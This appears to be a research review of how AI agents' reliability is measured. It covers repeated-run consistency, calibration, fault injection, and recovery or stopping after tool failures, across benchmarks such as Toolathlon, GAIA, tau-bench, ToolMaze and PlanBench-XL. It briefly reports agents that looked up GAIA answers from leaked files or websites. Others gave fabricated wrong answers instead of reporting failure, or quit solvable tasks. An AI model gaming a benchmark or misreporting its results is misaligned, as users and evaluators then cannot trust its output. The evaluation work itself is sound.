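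A perfect first plan is not direct evidence that an agent can write a good second plan after a failure. The second plan has to use facts that did not exist when the agent wrote the first, such as which tool failed, what the agent has already downloaded and how much of its budget remains. A whole-plan test ends before any of these facts exist, and better grading cannot fix this because there is no second plan to grade.

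If all three premises hold, an agent can have a perfect procedure score and no ability to recover, but the premises do not show that such agents are common. The correlation of 0.68 suggests that making a first plan and responding to failure depend partly on the same abilities, though it comes from 12 older models and a test of one action.

### The case for keeping to the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides evidence that procedure matters. It reanalyzes the benchmark Toolathlon, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Lee compared those runs with a "canonical path", the set of tools, in any order, that more than half of the successful runs on a task used. To avoid circularity, Lee built the set without runs by models from the same family as the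 one being tested.

In the 488 combinations with enough data, successful runs were on average closer to the canonical path than failed ones, by 0.060 in Jaccard similarity (95 per cent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The result held up under several checks, including one that controlled for run length. In about 40 per cent of the combinations, however, the successful runs were no closer to the path.

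After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set too. Lee concludes that random variation makes a capable agent drift off the path, and that the drift causes the failure.

The causal claim depends on the assumption that the randomness in a model's sampling is unrelated to how a run would otherwise have turned out. This is plausible, and comparing a model with itself on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty. But it does not make adherence to the path random, because adherence develops during the run, along with everything else that affects success. For example, an agent might by chance pass a wrong argument to the right tool, get nothing useful back, try other tools and eventually fail. Lee records tool names but not arguments, so the data would not show the original mistake, and the later departure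 from the path would look like the cause of the failure. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor of this kind could explain both the departure and the failure.

The difference between successful and failed runs was close to zero through the first half of a run, barely detectable at 75 per cent of its length and clear only at the end. Lee takes this timing as evidence of gradual drift, but runs that were already in trouble would produce the same pattern. How early an agent first left the path was also unrelated to whether it succeeded, which is surprising if departures compound.

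Part of the late difference may be built into the measure. In Lee's example, the model GLM-4.6 has to create a milestone on the coding site GitHub, and the canonical set contains tools for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task done. One run finished in six steps. Another made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more calls outside the set and never wrote the file. Because writing the file is part of the canonical set, the second run's low score is partly another measure of its failure.

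Lee proposes an experiment that could settle whether adherence causes success. It would split a run at the 75 per cent mark, steer one copy back towards the canonical tools, and leave the other alone. Without such a test, the paper estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. This estimate assumes that adherence causes success and that a restarted run would be as close to the canonical path as a successful one.

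Sun and colleagues did intervene, but on plans instead of actions. They had three models write a plan for each of 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, then ran the agent with either the original plan or a version the model had revised after criticism. The revised plans improved average scores by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on one benchmark and by 0.03 to 0.07 on the other, where scores run from 0 to 1. The critic could see reference solutions, though it was told not to reveal them, so an agent working alone might gain less. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that a better plan leads to better execution.

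### When both can be true

These findings are compatible with the argument about resilience if the value of the usual path depends on whether its tools still work. When they do, and most successful runs use the same ones, an agent that uses a different tool has often made a mistake, and returning to the path is good advice. But if a tool on the path has failed permanently, staying on it means repeating a call that cannot succeed.

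Whether strict adherence helps an agent overall depends on how often its tools fail. Suppose adherence raises the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points when the tools work, but lowers it by 50 when one of them has failed permanently. If f is the share of runs with such a failure, adherence helps overall only when 5(1 − f) is greater than 50f, or when f is below about 9 per cent. The strict agent would therefore have an advantage on a benchmark in which tools almost never fail.

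The case for adherence is weaker when a task has several good routes, even if nothing fails. If half the successful runs search the web and the other half query a database directly, neither tool appears in more than half of the runs, so the canonical set includes only the tools that both routes share.

Lee's measure also cannot distinguish drift from recovery. An agent that drifts off task and an agent that works around a dead server both use tools outside the set, while an agent that calls the dead server twenty times uses none. In Toolathlon, agents retried the same tool after about 47 per cent of errors, in successful and failed runs alike. To tell a useful detour from a harmful one, an evaluator needs to know which tool failed, when, and whether a retry would have worked.

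## Reliability over repeated and altered runs

A single run of a task cannot show whether the next run would end the same way. In Toolathlon, models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics that reveal such differences. The metrics are grouped under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

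Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody can list in advance the tasks and tools an agent will encounter, and it is unclear whether a correct result reached by unsafe means counts as a failure. They offer their metrics as a working substitute.

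### Two agents that both average 60 per cent

Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. The main metric, outcome consistency, requires several runs of each task. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t, and there are T tasks, then:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

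Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 30 of its 50 runs. The first always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1 on each task and 1 overall. The second succeeds three times in five on every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent. The second is unreliable on every task, though running it again will often help if the user can recognise a right answer.

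Two other common measures distinguish the two agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For the first agent, both are 60 per cent for any k. If the second agent's true chance of success on each task is 60 per cent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent, and its pass^3 is 0.6³, or 22 per cent. With five runs, these become 99 and 8 per cent.

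In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why an evaluator should compute these figures for each task before averaging. Both agents have a pooled success rate of 0.6. Cubing that rate gives 22 per cent, which is right for the second agent but far too low for the first.

Small numbers of runs also make the estimates noisy. The standard estimator of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs on a task, only one of the ten possible sets of three contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10 per cent. For an agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent, that is less than half the true value of 21.6 per cent. These errors cancel out when averaged over many tasks, but outcome consistency has a bias that averaging does not remove. An agent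 with a true 50 per cent chance on every task should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average over five runs because some tasks would have mostly successes or mostly failures by chance.

The remaining consistency metrics compare how the runs unfolded. One measures whether an agent takes the same kinds of action each time, and another measures whether it takes them in the same order. A third measures how much its use of time, money and computing power varies.

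An agent can also be consistently wrong. In the job-training example, the agent would download the same incomplete file and report the same wrong effect every time, so its outcome consistency would be 1.

### Altered runs and stated confidence

Robustness means performing as well when conditions change. Each of its three metrics divides accuracy in altered runs by accuracy in clean ones, with a cap at 1. For injected faults:

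fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy in clean runs, 1)

The first metric divides an agent's success rate with faults by its success rate in clean runs, so an agent that solves 57 per cent of its tasks with faults and 60 per cent in clean runs scores 0.95. The second metric uses altered tool and data formats, so that a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. The third uses reworded requests.

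GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, with typos and abbreviations to imitate real users. The rewordings are meant to keep the meaning, but one published example makes the task easier by naming the city. The original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the reworded task is to find the population of Paris.

Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each run, the agent rates its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. (Handling uncertainty while a study is still under way is a different skill.) Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, so that results given 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 means the ratings carry no information.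 The Brier score covers both. With confidence cᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, and an outcome yᵢ of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Statisticians normally report the average squared error itself, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

If the first agent in the pair reports 60 per cent confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect, its discrimination is no better than chance and its Brier score is 0.76. If it instead reports 100 per cent on the six tasks it always solves and 0 on the rest, all three scores reach 1. The second agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, so its Brier score cannot exceed 0.76 unless it can detect signs of failure in a particular run.

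Calibration and the Brier score both depend on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy on both, so it appears to become more predictable as it solves more tasks, even if it gets no better at predicting its own failures.

To measure safety, a model judge looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rates how much harm each could do. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

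### Results for 15 models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each attempted the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, since earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The protocol specifies five runs per task and sets each model's sampling temperature to zero where the developer allows it. This removes deliberate randomness, so the remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding errors and server load, and an agent may vary more in ordinary use.

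Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes several problems the team fixed before the final version. The scaffold had let agents reach a file containing GAIA's answers, and some agents had visited websites that host them. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Flaws like these distort consistency scores as well as accuracy scores, since an agent that always looks up the answer, or always fails, gets the same result each time.

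The team also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. In the preprint, any task with mixed results scored 0, so a task solved in four of five runs scored the same as one solved half the time. Under the corrected formula, a task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36. Outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that 24 months of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over the two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

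The contrast is real, but the two scales exaggerate it. Reliability scores start high, with less room to improve, because an agent that fails consistently still scores well on consistency. On GAIA, Princeton lists an agent with 12.9 per cent accuracy that ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Accuracy and overall reliability are also strongly correlated, at about 0.92, and the six most accurate agents on the dashboard are the six most reliable.

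Outcome consistency improved least clearly. Even the best score on GAIA, 0.84, means that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for the oldest model in the study. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 per cent and 0.829 for a model released two years later. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, since 79.5 per cent is 62 successes in 78 runs. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

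A difference of two tasks is also weak evidence of a trend. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in an average score into two parts, one from the randomness of individual runs and the other from the choice of tasks. Extra runs reduce only the first part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error about a third of its proper size. With 26 tasks, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points as an estimate for airline tasks in general, and more runs would barely reduce it.

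Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning, although independent steps can often be swapped without harm. Results also depended on the benchmark. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

### Better calibrated, but not always better at spotting failures

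Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Calibration and discrimination diverge in the scores for Google's models on Princeton's *Provider* page for the company.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Fault robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
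| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

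On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence ratings are better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash's but much worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The older model's ratings would have been more useful to someone who planned to check only the low-confidence answers, though its answers were wrong more often.

On τ-bench, the calibration scores of three of the four Gemini models are within about one point of their accuracy. An agent that reported near-certainty every time would produce the same pattern, and Rabanser and colleagues find severe overconfidence on τ-bench across all the models. Much of the apparent improvement in calibration there may therefore come from better accuracy. Claude models give better evidence of a real change in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that tended to understate its confidence.

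For a research agent, discrimination is more useful than calibration. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer, and is right about 80 per cent of the time, is well calibrated, but its user still has to check every report because right and wrong answers get the same score.

### Why the fault scores are so high

Most models scored near the maximum of 1 for fault robustness. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95, and the other scored 0.62. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.000 on τ-bench despite failing most of the tasks. Even old and weak models usually did as well with the injected faults as without them, which is evidence against any general claim that agents cannot cope with failure.

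How far the finding extends depends on the faults. The test intercepts each tool call and starts a simulated fault with probability 0.2. The paper describes up to three retries by the agent, but in its published pseudocode the code around the tool makes them automatically, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail. For any one call, the probability is:

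0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, a fault reached the agent on about one call in 48. An agent that made ten calls would finish 81 per cent of its runs without encountering one.

Most of the faults that do get through are easy to recognise, since nine in ten are time-outs, server errors, rate limits or failed connections. Incomplete responses, which resemble the truncated download, make up 5 per cent of faults and affect about one call in 950. The faults are also transient. Each new call has its own 2.1 per cent chance of failing, so an agent that repeats a failed call will nearly always succeed.

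The scores therefore show that agents can carry on after an occasional visible fault that a retry would clear. They provide almost no evidence about how agents handle a tool that stays broken or returns wrong data without an error message. Some other fault-injection studies report much larger drops in success, and one likely reason is that they inject different faults.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but remain sensitive to the wording of a request. On GAIA, robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The difference may come from how much each test disturbed the agent, because a reworded request affects every run from start to finish, while many runs in the fault test may have contained no fault that the agent could see.

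### Newer agents

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Other benchmarks have since repeated runs with later models but do not calculate the Princeton metrics.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated runs on 50 tasks. The steadiest model, from OpenAI's Sol line, had scores that varied between runs on 18 per cent of the tasks, while Anthropic's Sonnet had scores that varied on 46 per cent. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 19.3 per cent of its runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs (a pass@5 of about 28 per cent) but only 12 in all five (a pass^5 of about 14 per cent).

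An overall score can hide inconsistency between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent's overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet the agent passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Some newer results vary less between runs, in both success and failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical tasks with several stages, sorts its cases by the kind of decision the agent should reach. On the "stop" cases, GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On the "divert" cases, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task on all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring. Repeated runs help to identify an erratic agent, but on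 these cases they mostly confirmed a weakness that one run would have found.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability need not be measured separately because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. An agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent and can safely report certainty. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can study, while another with the same accuracy fails at random. High accuracy under standard conditions can also hide a sharp drop under slightly different ones.

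The reply is right about agents like the pair at 60 per cent, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy is perfect. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². At 60 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency can range from 0.04 to 1, and the two agents in the example are at the two extremes. At 95 per cent, the minimum is 0.81. Outcome consistency therefore adds little information beyond accuracy on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved.

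Consistency and accuracy can also improve for the same reason. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five groups of tasks, for example from 48 to 62 per cent in banking support. Its pass^k also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed, so the training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents were correct 90.2 per cent of the time when they chose much the same tools from run to run, and 61.2 per cent when they did not. Task difficulty could explain part of this gap, since easier tasks may leave less room for different choices. Differences in the arguments agents passed to the tools had no significant link to success.

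Other parts of reliability are harder to explain by capability alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more accurate than its predecessors but its ratings were less informative, so discrimination clearly needs to be measured separately. The fault test can't show whether resilience does too, because almost every model scored near the maximum and the test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

The second objection is that more reliability is not always better. A user who wants ideas for a study would not want the same list every time, and an agent that always follows one sequence of actions may adapt poorly. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for the single overall score, because the score then depends on each user's choices.

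For research agents, the objection applies much more to methods than to conclusions. Two runs on the same data should usually reach the same conclusion about whether the job-training scheme raised earnings, but they can use different methods. If one run found the missing records in a second archive, it would expose the error in the others but also lower the agent's consistency scores for both actions and results.

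## Finding another way after a failure

In the fault test by Rabanser and colleagues, a retry would clear nearly every fault. But retrying cannot fix a tool that has failed permanently or restore a file that the agent has overwritten. In those cases, the agent has to find another way to reach its goal, undo some of its own work, or stop and report that it cannot reach the goal.

### Which failure calls for which response

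*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by their source. An internal error is the agent's own mistake, such as passing a wrong argument to a function. An external error has a cause outside the agent's control, such as an airline's booking service having no suitable flights. Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as an overloaded server, may clear by the next attempt, while a persistent one, such as a withdrawn service, never will.

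In the job-training example, if the archive's server times out during the download, the agent should retry, provided that repeating the request has no side effects. If the archive has closed, the agent can switch to another that holds the same records. If no other archive has them but tax records would show the same people's earnings, the agent has to replan, because tax records have different columns and may need a different regression. If no suitable data exist, it should stop and say so.

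An internal error can call for a fifth response, which is to undo the mistake. Suppose the agent saved its cleaned data over the original file and later finds that it dropped the wrong rows. Every tool still works, but rerunning a corrected script would only process the damaged file. The agent must first restore the original or download it again.

The agent often can't tell at first whether a fault is transient. Suppose a tool normally works on 80 per cent of calls and a substitute works on 60 per cent. The tool fails, and the agent estimates a probability π that the fault is persistent. A retry then succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the agent should retry if π is below 25 per cent and otherwise use the substitute.

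If the retry also fails, the agent should raise π, its estimate of the probability that the fault is persistent. A persistent fault always makes the retry fail, while a transient one does so only a fifth of the time, so π becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 56 per cent. Another retry would succeed only 36 per cent of the time, so the agent should switch to the substitute.

### What a retry is worth

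Suppose a task needs three calls, each of which works 80 per cent of the time. Without retries, all three succeed with probability 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If the agent retries each failed call once, a call fails only if both attempts fail, so each call succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. All three then succeed 88 per cent of the time (0.96³).

This assumes that every fault is transient. If half the faults are persistent, a retry raises the success rate to only 88 per cent for a call and 68 per cent for the whole task. If all of them are persistent, the task's success rate stays at 51 per cent however often the agent retries.

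*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) also uses an 80 per cent success rate as its base setting. It has 5,040 tasks built from 30 simulated software tools, which fail at random with errors such as time-outs and invalid inputs. The agent has ten turns per task. Each task description comes in four versions: on its own, with instructions to reason step by step, with a good plan, and with a deliberately flawed plan.

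The good plans come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The model specifies the possible states of a task, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving it means finding the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) with the highest expected total reward.

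The three-call task gives a small example. Let V(k, t) be the probability of finishing when k calls remain and the agent has t turns left. The next call either works or doesn't, so:

V(k, t) = 0.8 V(k − 1, t − 1) + 0.2 V(k, t − 1)

V is 1 when no calls remain, and 0 when calls remain but the turns have run out. With three calls and three turns, V is 51 per cent. A fourth turn raises it to 82 per cent, and ten turns in total raise it above 99.9 per cent. If the agent could also choose between tools, the equation would take the largest value over the available choices.

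ResiliBench's version is larger. According to Papernotes' *ResiliBench*, a summary of the paper, its states record which tools have run and how far the task has progressed. The reward first favours finding the necessary tools, then using them efficiently in the right order. A neural network learns an approximately optimal policy by trial and error, and the sequence it produces becomes the plan in the prompt.

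Across seven models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate averaged 51.4 per cent with the plain description and 62.1 per cent with the good plan. Telling the models to reason step by step made no difference, at 50.8 per cent. The result for the plain description is close to the 51 per cent in the three-call example, but the models may still have retried failed calls. Ao and colleagues also require the right tools in the right order, so a run can fail even if every call eventually works.

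Models given a flawed plan averaged 54.3 per cent, slightly better than with no plan at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1 per cent with the good plan to 20.0 per cent with the flawed one, while GPT-5-mini rose from 60.7 to 63.5, according to Papernotes. If the averages cover the same seven models, Gemini's drop alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference between the average scores with good and flawed plans. Apparently, some models follow a bad plan to its end, while others correct it as they go.

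The good plan specifies in advance what the agent should do, so these results provide little evidence about whether it could find another route by itself. They also don't show how much the faults reduce performance, since all four versions have the same failure rate. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does vary the rate, rejecting 0, 10 or 30 per cent of tool calls at random. Performance fell noticeably even at 10 per cent, on both easy and hard tasks. An agent that always retried, and had enough steps, should have performed almost as well at that rate as with no rejections.

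### Disabling the first route

*Hell or High Water* tests agents on a fault that no retry can fix. It starts from a public set of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that gives the answer. Wang, Hager and colleagues kept questions whose query contains a smaller query, because these can be solved in at least two ways. For example, one function might list all customers who spent more than the average, or one function might compute the average and another list the customers who spent more than a given amount.

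A program turned the queries into 4,450 Python functions, and a language model wrote their documentation. The test then runs in four steps:

1. The agent receives one of 830 questions and describes the kind of function it needs to a search tool, which returns possible matches.
2. It picks a function and writes code to call it.
3. The benchmark disables the first function the agent tries as part of a solution. The agent gets a clear message that the function is unavailable and that it should try a different one.
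4. The agent searches for another route, which always exists, and its final answer must match the output of the original query.

Because the fault affects whichever solution the agent tries first, an agent cannot avoid it by a lucky choice. All the models did much worse than in clean runs:

| Model | Clean runs | First function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
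| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

These 2025 results are for models that have since been superseded, and Wang and colleagues did not include reasoning models in the main experiment, but the pattern is still informative. Gemini led GPT-4o by 11 points in clean runs but by less than 3 when the first function failed. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the failure reduced their accuracy by about as much as it did for smaller models.

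The drop is partly due to poor search. In 53 to 66 per cent of failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. Finding a second route takes more searching, so an agent that searches poorly will also appear to recover poorly. In a separate test, Wang, Hager and colleagues removed the search tool and put the functions directly in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the three relevant functions, disabling one barely reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy. With 81 functions in the prompt, its accuracy under the fault was below 40 per cent.

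Ambiguous questions also contributed to the loss of accuracy. When the prompt included clarifying details, Qwen's accuracy with the fault rose from 35.3 to 47.7 per cent, which was 33 per cent below its accuracy without the fault, instead of 45 per cent below. So Qwen could usually switch to another function when the question was clear and the alternatives were provided, but it had difficulty finding them among thousands of functions.

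### Swapping one tool or a whole sequence

*When Tools Fail* introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that compares transient with persistent faults and easy workarounds with hard ones. It has 400 tasks, such as checking a share price and converting it to euros, built on 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either transient or persistent and either silent or accompanied by an error message. Silent faults, which cause the largest drops in performance, also require the agent to notice that something has failed.

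For visible faults, the error message indicates which response is right. A transient fault might return "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and a persistent one "Tool Permanently Removed". As in *Hell or High Water*, when a task has alternative tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent chooses first. The models received either a standard prompt or one that warned them that tools may fail, suggested trying other combinations, and told them to stop and report if nothing worked. This table shows success rates for tasks with visible faults:

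| Model | No fault | Transient | Transient, with warning | Persistent | Persistent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 48.8% | 18.8% | 24.0% |

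Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without faults but the second-lowest with persistent faults. With transient faults, the warning restored nearly all of the model's lost success rate, so the model could retry but often didn't without the warning. This effect is much larger than the one Rabanser and colleagues found with their transient faults, probably because ToolMaze's faults affect a tool that the task needs, and ToolMaze does not retry automatically before the agent sees the error.

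A quarter of the tasks have no alternative to the broken tool, and under a persistent fault the agent can succeed on these only by stopping. In one group of the remaining tasks, the agent can usually swap in a single equivalent tool, while in another it has to replace a whole sequence of tools with a different sequence. Without faults, the models did about equally well on both groups. With a persistent fault and the standard prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 68 per cent of the first group and 38 per cent of the second, GLM-5.1 on 67 and 28, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55 and 23. Success at swapping one tool for another therefore doesn't imply that an agent can rebuild a plan.

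*When Tools Fail* also argues that recovery is a separate ability that improves slowly with scale. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. This evidence is weak because the models come from different families and the recovery figure is an average that includes silent faults, on which all six scored very low.

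The program that runs the test also has a flaw. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept all of them in the history. The model then treated the calls that never ran as completed. Scores may therefore understate some models' abilities, in tests with or without a fault.

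*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find longer workarounds. It has 327 retail tasks that draw on 1,665 tools, and the shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine calls. The agent sees only the tools it searches for, and it can search for tools that use the information it has or produce the information it needs. The benchmark blocks some solutions by replacing tools they rely on with broken or misleading ones, but always leaves at least one complete solution available.

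With no routes blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 fell to about 30 per cent when a single route was left open, and to 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest one. Some of this last drop comes from the route's length alone, so a fairer comparison would include tasks with no blocking whose only solution is equally long.

In *Hell or High Water*, most failing agents never found the right tool, but in PlanBench-XL they had often found a useful tool and not used it. Liu and colleagues took the failed runs and looked at the calls that made no progress towards the answer. In 71 per cent of these cases with blocking, and 78 per cent without, the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to use the tools they had retrieved most recently, but the useful one had often appeared earlier.

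More exploration did not help much. When an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than 5 points, even though the instruction revealed that the answer was wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which introduces the benchmark ToolBench-X, reaches a similar conclusion. All the benchmark's tasks remain solvable after a tool becomes unreliable, and the paper attributes failures more to missed anomalies and ineffective recovery than to too few tool calls or too small a budget.

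Agents also struggle when a tool keeps working but starts to behave differently. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with uninformative names, so they had to discover by trial and error what each one did. It then changed some of the tools' behaviour. Agents that had worked out the original behaviour did not reliably adapt to the new one.

### Knowing when to stop

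An agent that never stops searching is no more useful than one that gives up too soon. To test when agents stop, Wang, Hager and colleagues gave them only irrelevant functions, which made the questions impossible to answer. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. The number of turns an agent used shows when it stopped, but not whether it reported failure honestly or made up an answer.

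ToolMaze tests this more directly with tasks that have no alternative route. With the standard prompt, the nine models stopped correctly in only 1 to 9 per cent of these tasks when the fault was persistent and visible. With the warning, the rate rose to 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 60 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The very low scores with the standard prompt are partly due to the test itself. That prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping. An agent also fails if it calls any later tool after the fault, even when it has recognised the problem. A user might be content with an agent that did what it could and clearly reported the missing step.

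Encouraging an agent to stop can also make it stop too early. With the warning, GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 86 per cent of the persistent faults that had no workaround. But on tasks that required a different sequence of tools, the warning lowered its recovery rate from 11 to 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on both kinds of task, so not every model shows this trade-off.

GPT-5.4 made the same kind of mistake in PlanBench-XL. The prompt says that every task can be solved, yet in 81 per cent of its failures with blocking, the model ended by saying that it could not find or verify the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash instead gave a wrong value in 66 per cent of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until the end in 85 per cent. All three behaviours score zero, although GPT-5.4's is by far the least harmful to a researcher.

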